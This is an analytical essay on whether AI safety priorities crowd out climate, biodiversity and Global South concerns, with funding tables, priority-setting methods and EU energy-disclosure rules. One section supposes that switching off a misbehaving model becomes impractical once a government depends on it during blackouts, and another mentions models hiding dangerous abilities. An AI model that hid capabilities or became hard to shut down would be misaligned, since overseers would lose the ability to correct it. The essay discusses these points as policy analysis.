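If concern about powerful AI were displacing the other concerns, they should get more attention when it weakens. Concern about powerful AI weakened sharply in 2025, at least among G7 governments.

The G7's *Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025) does not contain the words "safety", "climate" or "emissions". The leaders promised to "power AI now and into the future". They acknowledged pressure on power grids and unspecified "negative externalities", and committed to looking for solutions that preserve natural resources. They offered more to poorer countries, promising wider access and investment in locally led projects.

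*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counted 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 G7 summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. At the 2025 summit, only 8 of 47 did.

The *Energy and AI Work Plan*, agreed by G7 energy ministers in October 2025, put reliable and affordable electricity first. Reporting on AI's use of resources would be voluntary. The ministers also wanted to explore using AI to reduce the burden of regulatory reviews for energy projects, which could speed up approval of wind farms, but also of gas plants and mines.

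The environment gained some ground at the Paris summit in February 2025, which played down safety. There, 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. But the United States and Britain rejected it, and four months later the G7 leaders left out both climate and safety.

Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying and AI's commercial success. But France changed course before Trump's return. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and one of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company.

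Competition explains the losses for both AI safety and these other problems better than displacement does. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered dangerous capabilities alongside bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and President Trump rescinded the whole order. His administration's AI Action Plan also recommended removing climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. Its officials already opposed climate policy, so concern about superintelligence isn't needed to explain that recommendation. The same administration disrupted foreign aid, which probably hurt poorer countries more than any change in AI research agendas did.

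But the two concerns did not recover together. At the G7's Evian summit in June 2026, leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of increasingly capable frontier models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the summit, according to Euronews (2026). In *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) compared the summit's texts with goals their team had set beforehand. They found nothing that matched the goal on AI's energy and resource use, and graded the summit F on both climate change and the environment. Those grades cover far more than AI, so they suggest the G7 had lost interest in environmental commitments generally.

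### An agenda that covers everything

Some people who work on capability risk have the opposite worry, that safety work will become less effective if it covers every harm connected with AI. An institute with 50 staff covering 30 subjects can't study any of them deeply. A company that must report on every harm may write a paragraph about each without investigating any of them.

A wide agenda can also attract opponents. Kraus observes that "AI safety" sometimes includes misinformation, diversity and climate change, and that this may lead the Trump administration to distrust any discussion of AI risk, even when those subjects are a small part of it. Consistent with this, the administration has since restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, which do not involve climate or diversity.

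Broad state laws against algorithmic discrimination have failed, while legislators in both parties have passed narrow ones on chatbots and data centres. Campaigners who want data centres to disclose their emissions may therefore do better with a separate bill than with an extra clause in a frontier safety law. The risk of dilution is a reason to keep each law and team focused, but it doesn't justify leaving a subject without any law or team.

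### Alliance and conflict

Researchers on AI safety and on AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and injustice, seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the two fields depend on a handful of people.

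Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, recommend "critical bridging", in which the camps keep their disagreements but work together on problems they share. The paper's three alternatives are confrontation, ignoring each other, and working separately side by side. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, also wants governments to address both kinds of risk, and suggests the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, as forums for this.

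Disclosure is probably the easiest shared goal. A regulator who knows how much electricity a company's largest training runs use can estimate their emissions and, roughly, how much computing went into the model. Liability could also serve both camps, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test whether its model mistranslates prescriptions or helps with cyberattacks. Liability works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and for emissions, because no victim can trace the damage to one data centre.

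A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data centre construction until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labour protections. It also includes measures to protect local communities. Congress has not passed it, but residents worried about their water supply and researchers worried about losing control of AI both have a reason to support it.

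The camps concerned with extinction and with present harms split publicly in May 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "ghost story" was drawing attention away from the problems regulation needed to solve. The statement was a single sentence that proposed no policy, so it gave people concerned about present harms nothing to support. Biden's executive order on AI that October offered something to both camps. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

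An alliance for slower building would be harder to extend to the Global South. Many governments there want more computing power and may see slower building as the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. A local ban may also just move a data centre to a place with a dirtier grid or less water, which would help neither the climate nor anyone trying to slow frontier model development.

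## Whether the AI safety field is the right body to act

The critics' fourth premise, fit, is that people who work on AI safety and governance are well placed to reduce harm to the climate, other species and people in poorer countries. This may differ between funders and researchers. A donor can move a grant to another subject at short notice, but a researcher who has spent ten years studying neural networks can't quickly become a hydrologist.

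### Three ratios

Donors who compare causes often use a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that advises people on careers, credits the original version to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In its quantitative form, each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
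- tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying them gives:

(good done / share solved) × (share solved / proportional increase) × (proportional increase / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

"Share solved" and "proportional increase" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. That leaves the good done by an extra dollar, which is the marginal value a donor wants to know.

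Suppose people lose 10 million years of healthy life to a disease each year, and doubling the money spent on it would solve a tenth of the problem. A 1% increase in spending would then solve about 0.1% of the problem and save 10,000 years of healthy life. If the world spends $100 million a year on the disease, that 1% increase costs $1 million, or $100 for each year of life. If the world already spent $10 billion a year and nothing else were different, the same $1 million would save only 100 years.

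A donor needs the three factors only if she can't estimate the good done per dollar directly. They help partly because spending totals are fairly easy to find.

The framework favours neglected problems because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve about as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The online essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. This objection has some force, because returns don't always diminish that way. A vaccination programme with a fixed cost per child may get nearly constant returns until it has reached most children, while in a new field there may be nothing useful to fund yet.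 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons.

### What each field gets

Climate work gets by far the most money. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) estimate that public and private climate investment reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025, a third of the minimum of $6.2 trillion a year they think the world will need by 2035. India questions the scope and methods behind these totals in *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the UN climate process. Philanthropic funding is much smaller. In *Funding trends 2026*, ClimateWorks (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of all charitable giving.

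IISD's *UNEP Report Calls for Increase in NbS Investment to Meet Global Goals* (2026) cites a UN estimate that $220 billion went to nature-based solutions, such as restoring forests and wetlands, in 2023. *Biodiversity Finance Trends 2025* (2025) reports that developing countries received $16.8 billion specifically for biodiversity that year. International philanthropy for biodiversity came to about $0.6 billion, but that figure covers only 47 foundations and is probably too low.

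The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) reports that net development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and projects a further fall of 6.9% to $152 billion in 2026.

Figures for AI safety are much rougher. Estimates from 2023 and 2024 put philanthropic spending at around $100 million a year. They exclude government institutes and AI companies' own safety teams, and the field has grown quickly since, so the total is now probably several times higher.

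| Field | Yearly amount | Effect of an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2025 | $2.06 trillion | 1 part in 2 million |
| Nature-based solutions, 2023 | $220 billion | 1 part in 220,000 |
| Development aid, 2026 | $152 billion | 1 part in 152,000 |
| Biodiversity finance for developing countries, 2023 | $16.8 billion | 1 part in 17,000 |
| Philanthropy for cutting emissions, 2024 | $11.7 to 18.4 billion | 1 part in 12,000 to 18,000 |
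| International philanthropy for biodiversity, 2023 | $0.6 billion | 1 part in 600 |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, around 2024 | roughly $0.1 billion | 1 part in 100 |

On these figures, AI safety is about 20,000 times as neglected as climate change if the comparison uses all climate finance, but only 100 to 200 times as neglected if it uses philanthropy for both. The smaller ratio is more useful to a donor. The climate total includes about $330 billion that households spent on items like electric cars and heat pumps, and that spending doesn't fund the work a donor might support, such as campaigns for cleaner power grids.

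The ranking also depends on the figure for AI safety funding, which is the least reliable number in the table. If AI safety now gets $1 billion a year, it is still more neglected than climate philanthropy but less neglected than international philanthropy for biodiversity. The table also covers only neglectedness, which is one factor out of three. A donor who thinks nobody knows how to control advanced AI could accept that the field is neglected and still prefer to pay for malaria nets.

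Recent funding cuts have made several fields more neglected, so judgments from a few years ago that they had enough money need rechecking. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6% between 2024 and 2026. If returns are logarithmic, a fall that large would make an extra dollar do about two and a half times as much good as before, and perhaps more if governments cut some of the best projects along with the worst. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, reports that new public pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change have dropped by more than 70% this year. According to Carbon Brief, delegates at the biodiversity talks in Yerevan pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

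A funding gap is different from neglectedness, because some gaps don't close with more donations. The world is about $700 billion a year short of what it needs to meet its biodiversity targets. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025) lists a target of raising only $200 billion from all sources, and another of cutting or reforming $500 billion of harmful subsidies. Farm ministries control many of those subsidies, and experts on language models have no special influence over them.

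### AI's share of each problem

Climate change and poverty receive a lot of funding, but AI's environmental footprint and the harm AI does in poorer countries are much narrower subjects that could still be badly neglected.

AI causes roughly 0.14 to 0.6% of the world's CO2 emissions. If work on those emissions is as tractable as other climate work, it is relatively neglected when it gets less than the same share of climate funding, which for philanthropy is between about $16 million and $110 million a year. The published totals don't show how much it actually gets. Abraham and colleagues list $2 billion for the whole information and communications technology sector, about 0.1% of all climate finance, but a wind farm that supplies a data centre would presumably be counted under energy instead.

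A lot of work also helps with the problem indirectly. Chip designers want their chips to use less electricity because it costs their customers money, and technology companies buy clean power partly for their reputations. 80,000 Hours recommends leaving such work out of the neglectedness score and lowering the tractability score instead, since other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas. On that reasoning, a donor should probably not pay for more efficient chips, but she might pay for analysts who press companies to report peak water use or the energy their AI agents consume, because companies have little commercial reason to report either.

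Defining a problem narrowly can also make it look more urgent than it is. 80,000 Hours gives the example that "combating malaria" scores better than "global health" simply because malaria is one of the more promising parts of global health. A very narrow problem, such as the electricity used by AI video tools in Portugal, may have no funders at all and so count as infinitely neglected, even though hardly anyone would benefit from a campaign about it. To avoid such results, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

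Nobody can do the same calculation for wildlife or poorer countries, because AI's share of the harm to them is unknown. Spending to reduce the harm in poorer countries is also hard to trace, since aid statistics would normally record a test of a clinic's AI tool as health spending.

Health budgets are now an unlikely source of money for testing chatbots. The OECD projects that health aid will fall by 29 to 46% between 2024 and 2026. In Malawi, where foreign sources pay for about 60% of health spending, it projects a fall of 50.8%. A health ministry losing half its aid will probably buy medicines before it pays for chatbot tests. This is a good reason for AI funders to pay for them, even if they don't want to become health charities.

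### The case for dividing the work

Climate scientists know more about the climate than AI safety researchers do, and aid agencies know more about poverty. Each group will usually achieve more by sticking to its own subject. Few people know how to check whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, while universities have trained hydrologists and development economists for decades. An experienced model tester who moves into flood forecasting starts as a beginner there and is hard to replace in AI safety.

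Safety researchers who move to climate work could lose much of their impact. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. The exact multiple is doubtful, but an excellent safety researcher would probably do less good as an average climate analyst, even if climate change is the more important problem.

This is a strong argument against moving established safety researchers into climate or poverty work in general. It applies much less to money, which needs no retraining, or to students who haven't specialised yet. It also depends on someone else doing the climate and poverty work. A problem between two fields can be neglected because each expects the other to handle it. For example, climate researchers may leave the energy use of AI agents to computer scientists, who may consider it an environmental matter.

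### What AI specialists can add

Unlike most climate scientists and aid workers, AI specialists have contacts inside AI companies, understand data on computing, and have experience testing models. How much these advantages help depends on the task.

| Task | Who is best placed to lead | What AI safety and governance specialists could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a power grid's emissions | energy regulators and engineers | forecasts of demand from AI |
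| Measuring the energy AI agents use | AI companies and model testers | test tasks and a standard way to report results |
| Surveying wildlife before construction | ecologists | almost nothing |
| Testing medical advice in Tigrinya | clinicians who speak it | test methods and access before release |
| Letting people appeal against welfare decisions | lawyers and the welfare office | records of how the system decided |

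Energy measurement shows both the value of this expertise and its limits. A tester who gives an agent a set of programming tasks already records how many it completes. If she runs an open model on her own servers, she can also read the electricity meter with almost no extra effort. When a closed model runs in the company's data centre, she sees only the output and the time it took, so she needs the company to supply the energy figures. An institute that already negotiates with the company for early access is in a better position to ask for them than a climate scientist.

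Law can make such access more reliable. Under the EU's AI Act, most makers of general-purpose models must document the computing power used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Officials who check the computing figure to decide whether a model needs closer supervision could check the energy figure at the same time. This is work for AI governance more than for research on controlling advanced systems, though critics sometimes ask the control researchers to do it.

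Language testing is an even better fit, because a safety tester would use many of the same skills to look for dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya as in English. A safety institute would need Tigrinya-speaking clinicians to write the questions and judge the answers. The clinicians would find it hard to do the work without the institute, because they can test a product once it is on sale, but the institute may be able to test it while the company can still change it.

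Where companies give AI safety institutes access voluntarily, they may share less with an institute that also publishes embarrassing figures about their water use. Many safety researchers work for AI companies or hope to, which could make them reluctant to criticise a new data centre. Independent environmental groups should therefore keep their own analysts, even if the safety field takes on some of the work of measuring environmental impact.

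The AI safety field is therefore plausibly the right body to act on disclosure and language tests, but the case is weak for power grids, welfare law and nearly everything that would protect wildlife directly.

### Waiting for advanced AI to solve the rest

Some people reject all of these tasks because they expect safe advanced AI to solve climate change and poverty anyway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. If he is right, researchers who help make advanced AI safe are also doing the most useful thing they can for the climate, so safety should come first.

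AI may well help to invent better batteries, crops and vaccines, but poor countries also need money to use what has already been invented. Abraham and colleagues report that the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and that most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than their fossil-fuelled alternatives. Yet the least developed countries, where about one person in seven lives, received only $36 billion of climate finance in 2024, less than 2% of the world total. They can't easily borrow the money to build plants that would be cheap to run. Governments are also cutting aid for fighting malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent and treat.

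Greater wealth doesn't guarantee greater generosity either. The OECD calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if donor countries had kept giving the same share of their national income as in 2025, but they chose to cut aid instead. If AI made rich countries much richer, they could more easily afford to be generous, but voters and governments would still have to choose to be. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the optimists, wrote in 2024 that he was less confident about AI's ability to reduce inequality than about its ability to invent technologies.

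The best reply is that cheap technology does not depend entirely on generosity to spread. Climate finance in emerging and developing economies, excluding China and the least developed countries, has grown by 25% a year since 2022, faster than in any other group. If AI made clean power even cheaper, many countries would buy it out of self-interest. The optimistic argument is therefore fairly persuasive for middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, but least persuasive for the poorest countries, which critics have most reason to worry about.

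Some losses also can't be undone later. A child who dies of malaria in 2027 gains nothing from a vaccine that AI designs in 2035, and a species that dies out in the meantime is probably gone for good. Future technology might remove CO2 from the air, but it couldn't bring back people who had already died from the heat.

The prospect of advanced AI should still affect which projects people choose. Suppose a project would save 100 lives a year for 30 years, or 3,000 in total. If there is a 50% chance that AI will solve the problem completely after ten years, the project's expected benefit falls by a third to 2,000 lives, with 1,000 saved in the first decade and 1,000 over the following two. A project that saves 100 lives a year for only ten years loses nothing, while one that takes 15 years to save anyone loses half its expected benefit. Someone who expects advanced AI soon should therefore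 favour malaria nets over research that will take decades to produce results. They should also value temporary protection more highly. Keeping a frog species alive for ten years could be very valuable if better ways of restoring its habitat are coming.

The argument also supports safety work less than its proponents sometimes suppose. If advanced AI will arrive and turn out well regardless, another safety researcher adds nothing to its benefits. Her work contributes to a better climate only to the extent that it makes a good outcome more likely, so its expected value is the benefit of that outcome multiplied by the change in probability, which may be tiny. Because so much is at stake, even a tiny change could be worth more than anything else she might do. But she has to show this by comparing safety work with the alternatives, not just by pointing to what AI might one day invent.

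### AI safety in an unstable world

Another argument is that AI safeguards designed for stable conditions might fail if energy, minerals and ecosystems come under severe strain. Safety researchers mostly assume that AI will operate in a world much like the recent past, with working governments, reliable electricity and intact supply chains. This argument concerns how an already unstable society affects the risks of AI, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk concerns AI that gradually destabilises society.

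A safety plan that relies on switching off a model if it misbehaves looks sound when the model writes advertising copy. The plan would be harder to carry out if, after a month of blackouts, a government had put the model in charge of rationing electricity and the government's engineers no longer knew how to do the job by hand. Switching it off might cut the power to hospitals, so officials would hesitate even if they saw clear signs of trouble. Shortages could also lead a government to deploy a system before anyone had finished testing it, or to cut the budget of the institute that does the testing.

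Researchers could study this by taking an existing safety plan and changing one assumption at a time. They might ask whether the plan still works if the power fails for a week, if half the staff can't get to work, or if war stops the supply of chips. Some results could be reassuring. For example, a chip shortage would slow the training of more powerful models, which might give safety researchers more time. Nobody can say in advance whether resource stress raises or lowers the total risk, which is a good reason to investigate it.

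People who make this argument often support it with disputed claims about how soon the world will run short of materials. In 2021 Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland calculated how much metal it would take to replace fossil fuels, and concluded that supplies would fall far short. Critics replied that he had greatly overstated the need for batteries, partly by assuming battery types that manufacturers were already abandoning. Miners are also digging poorer copper ore than before, which takes more energy and leaves more waste. This doesn't prove that copper is running out, because better technology lets companies profitably mine ore they would once have left in the ground.

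The case for the proposed research doesn't depend on who is right about copper, because a war, a drought or a heatwave can disrupt power and supply chains even when metal is plentiful. According to the OECD, the crisis in the Middle East that began in February 2026 is already disrupting energy markets and global supply chains. Such shocks will become more common, and the research more urgent, if the pessimists about minerals are right. Even if they are wrong, a safety plan that fails in a blackout needs fixing, and the people who wrote it are the obvious ones to fix it.

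## Ways of setting priorities that would count these concerns

To compare causes by how much good an extra dollar does, a donor first has to decide what counts as good, and for whom. Measuring harm in dollars gives little weight to a street trader ruined by an AI system, and counting only human deaths gives none to the death of a frog. Several methods would make such losses count for more in a budget.

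### Equity weights

An equity weight multiplies a gain or loss by a number that depends on the income of the person affected:

weight = (average income / person's income)^power

The reasoning is that an extra dollar buys a poor person something more important than it buys a rich one. At power 1, doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. At higher powers, the value of a dollar falls faster as income rises. For someone with a twentieth of the average income, the weight is 20 at power 1, about 49 at power 1.3, which the British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses, and about 89 at power 1.5.

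Suppose a faulty AI update shuts down payment networks in two countries. In one, customers on average incomes lose $1 million. In the other, traders with a twentieth of that income lose $50,000. Without weights, the first loss is 20 times as large. If each loss is multiplied by average income divided by the income of the people affected, the two losses are equal. If that ratio is raised to the power 1.5, the traders' loss counts about four and a half times as much.

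These weights are meant for amounts of money. A funder who counts every death equally already treats rich and poor alike, and adding an equity weight would count one person's life as worth 20 of another's.

The main weakness of equity weights is that the result depends heavily on the power chosen, which is partly an ethical choice that data can't settle. The weights also leave out wildlife, and they don't show that a project is better than giving poor people cash. If a $100,000 test prevents $80,000 of losses among people with a twentieth of the average income, giving them the $100,000 would do more good, however large the weight, as long as delivering the cash costs little.

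### A budget split between moral outlooks

A funder may be unsure how much future generations count, or whether a species matters in itself. She could estimate how likely each moral view is to be right, multiply that probability by what would be at stake if it were, and fund the option with the highest expected value. But the view with the largest stakes then tends to determine how the whole budget is spent, even if she thinks it is probably wrong. If she gives only a 10% chance to the view that 100 billion future lives matter, she would still count them as 10 billion.

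She could avoid this by splitting the budget first. She might set aside half for future generations, 30% for people alive now and 20% for animals and nature, then spend each part according to that outlook. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification. It would probably make the most difference to biodiversity, which would get money without having to outweigh human deaths. However, that money would go to whatever helps wildlife most, which may have nothing to do with AI.

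The shares are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on how the funder lists the outlooks. If each outlook gets an equal share, dividing "animals and nature" into two outlooks gives that side more money without any new argument for it. A rigid split can also leave good projects unfunded. For example, a $100,000 hospital test might be worth $60,000 under the budget for present people, because it protects patients, and $60,000 under the budget for future generations, because it exposes hidden faults in a model. Neither budget would cover the test alone, but sharing the cost would benefit both.

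### Minimum protections

A minimum protection is a rule that applies however large the total benefit of breaking it. For example, a law could forbid a welfare office to stop a family's payments on an algorithm's advice without telling the family and offering an appeal. If officials compared only total costs and benefits, a saving of $10 million might outweigh the harm to a hundred families who wrongly lost their payments. Under the rule, they would have to notify the families and offer an appeal however much money the algorithm saved. A similar rule could forbid a data centre to take the last water source of a species, such as a snail, even if no one would pay to save that species.

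Such rules would probably make the most difference in poorer countries, where existing rules are often voluntary. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that where an active policy covered a subject, it was binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. It found evidence in only 45% of cases that governments in the South had put their policies into practice, so binding rules would also need officials to enforce them.

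An absolute rule can do more harm than it prevents. For example, requiring medical tools to be tested in every language can leave Tigrinya speakers with no approved tool. Almost every project also has some chance of causing a forbidden harm, so a rule against ever risking a death would ban even ambulances. Minimum protections therefore work best when they are few and require a procedure, such as an appeal or a community's consent. They are more useful to a regulator than to a donor, who still has to choose among the projects that break no rule.

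### Letting the people affected decide

The people who will live with a decision can also help make it. Before a city approves a data centre, randomly chosen residents could spend several weekends questioning engineers, farmers and the company, then vote on the conditions of the permit. They might know things that outsiders don't, such as which wells run dry first.

The same can be done between governments. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young campaigners from nine national groups, suggest that after each AI safety summit the organisers consult governments that did not attend and let them propose subjects for the next one. This would cost very little, but it would not reach those countries' citizens.

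The biggest difficulty with deliberation is that some of those affected, such as future generations and wildlife, can't take part. An engineered pandemic would affect everyone, so "those affected" doesn't help an organiser decide whom to invite. People can speak for other species, as Ireland's citizens' assembly on biodiversity loss did in 2023 when it recommended a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution. But residents of a district like Cerrillos have good reason to care more about their own water than about emissions that spread around the world. Deliberation therefore seems better suited to deciding on a local permit than to dividing an international budget, and it is worth people's time only if officials promise beforehand to follow the recommendations or explain why not.

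### One measure for several aims

A funder can avoid some moral disputes by choosing measures, such as disclosure of electricity use, that people support for different reasons. They don't need to agree on which problem is worse.

A measure designed to serve several aims may do little for any of them. One check is to compare its cost with the cost of pursuing each aim separately. Suppose a joint reporting system costs $10 million. If separate systems for climate and for tracking advanced AI would cost $8 million and $7 million, the joint system saves $5 million. If they would cost $3 million and $4 million, it wastes $3 million.

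### Dividing 100 units

An example with invented numbers shows how such judgements affect a budget. A funder has 100 units of money to divide among three problems. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending on a given problem does the same amount of good. Each problem has a weight, which measures how much good a given percentage increase in its funding does compared with the same increase for the others. The weight reflects both how large the problem is and how easy it is to reduce.

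| Problem | Weight | Money from others | Good done by the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability risk | 5 | 20 | 5 / 20 = 0.25 |
| Climate at large | 4 | 1,000 | 4 / 1,000 = 0.004 |
| AI harms in poor countries | 1 | 5 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |

The funder wants to maximise the sum, over all problems, of weight × ln(money from others + her money). The good done by the next unit of money is the problem's weight divided by all the money it already has, so she should always give that unit to the problem with the highest ratio.

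Her first 5 units go to capability risk, which lowers its ratio to 5 / 25 = 0.2, the same as for AI harms in poor countries. She then keeps the two ratios equal by keeping total funding for the two problems in proportion to their weights, 5 to 1. Together they receive 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 units, of which capability risk gets 104.2 and AI harms get 20.8. After subtracting what others gave, her share is 84.2 units for capability risk and 15.8 for AI harms. Both ratios are then 0.048, still twelve times the ratio for climate, so she gives climate nothing. She considers climate four times as important as AI harms in poor countries, but others already spend so much on it that her money would make little difference.

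If the weight for AI harms in poor countries rises from 1 to 5, it equals the weight for capability risk. Each problem should then have 62.5 units, so the funder gives 42.5 to capability risk and 57.5 to AI harms. Equity weights could produce a change of about this size. If lost income made up a fifth of the original weight, and deaths and illness the rest, multiplying the income part by 20 would raise the weight to 0.8 + 4 = 4.8. This assumes that the funder counts capability risk mainly in deaths, which equity weights do not change.

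Suppose she lists AI's own environmental footprint separately, and others spend only 1 unit on it. AI causes at most about 0.6% of the world's CO2 emissions, so a weight in proportion to climate's would be 0.024. Dividing that weight by others' spending gives a ratio of 0.024, half of what her money achieves elsewhere, so she would spend nothing on the footprint. Even if others spent 0.1 units on it, she would spend only 0.4 units.

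She might have good reasons for a higher weight, such as local water shortages, or permit conditions that cost little and affect a power plant for decades. She might also mistakenly give the footprint the weight of the whole climate problem.

| Version | Capability risk | Climate at large | AI harms in poor countries | AI's own footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 84.2 | 0 | 15.8 | not listed |
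| AI harms in poor countries raised to 5 | 42.5 | 0 | 57.5 | not listed |
| Footprint added, weight 0.024 | 84.2 | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Footprint added, weight 0.5 | 76.9 | 0 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Footprint added, weight 4 | 43.0 | 0 | 7.6 | 49.4 |

The last three versions use the original weight of 1 for AI harms in poor countries. Anyone who separates a small problem from a larger one also has to give the small problem a lower weight. With these numbers, the footprint gets money only if its weight is above about 0.048, or 1.2% of the weight for climate.

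### Who would pay for the main proposals

Companies would pay much of the cost of the measures critics propose, so a donor may only need to fund people who campaign for those measures or check the results.

| Measure | Who would probably pay | Effect on work on capability risks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy disclosure for AI models | AI companies | Helps a little, if regulators can use energy to check reported computing power |
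| Data centre reporting | Data centre operators | Mostly separate, but can show who is building the largest sites |
| Safety tests in low-resource languages | AI companies, with public money for small languages | Helps, because misuse in one language can endanger people anywhere |
| African safety institute | African governments and foreign donors | Competes for trained evaluators at first, then adds to their number |
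| Shared computers | Governments and development banks | Mixed, because more people could test open models but also modify them |
| Labour standards for data work | AI companies, through their suppliers | Mostly separate, but could improve the data used to train safety filters |

### Energy disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' energy use since August 2025, but it doesn't require them to publish the figures. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, companies have to provide the documentation only when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and officials must keep it confidential. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

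The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, added new bans and expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. The law's recitals, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give late technical standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 53, so the energy duty remains in place.

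Another gap in the duty is that a company that doesn't know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Such a figure can't serve as an independent check on the computing power the company reports, though an electricity meter reading could.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) criticised the Act for not addressing the energy that models use to answer requests, and proposed an interpretation that would include it. The omission matters more now that daily use causes more emissions than training. The paper also found that the Act ignores indirect emissions from AI applications, which would include those from any extra oil that AI helps companies extract.

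Even the duty to report energy used in development is in dispute. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, seems to exempt them from this duty in some circumstances. The European Ombudsman announced an inquiry into the complaint and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026 (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

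The Commission could fix some of this, because Article 53 lets it set methods for measuring energy use. It has consulted companies on how to measure the energy AI uses in training and daily use, and on a possible energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for the label. There is no public evidence so far that the duty has reduced energy use. The documents are confidential, so customers can't use them to choose an efficient model, and any effect would have to come through officials or companies that start measuring because they must.

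### Reporting by data centres

The EU's experience shows that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee useful data. A 2023 directive requires data centres to report their energy and water use, but *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) says that only 36% of those covered, around 770, had done so. The Commission considered only 80% of the data they sent accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, the EU has reliable data on about 29% of the centres.

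The public can see only national totals, not figures for individual sites. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed a confidentiality clause, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. Sources told them that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published the data. That is a weak defence when almost two thirds already don't report, and fines would address the problem more directly. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

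Some information on individual sites should become public in 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, subject to two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which would grade each site from A to G on energy and water efficiency and issue the first labels by 15 August 2027. The energy grade depends on the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Efficient cooling therefore improves the grade, but a site can get an A even if its computers do wasteful work.

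The water grade has a similar problem because it measures litres per kilowatt-hour used by the computers. A site with 1,000 megawatts of computers could use 2.4 million litres a day and still get an A, while a 50-megawatt site that used 1.3 million litres a day would get a G. If both drew on the same river, the A-rated site would do more harm. Local planners need to know total and peak water use as well as the grade.

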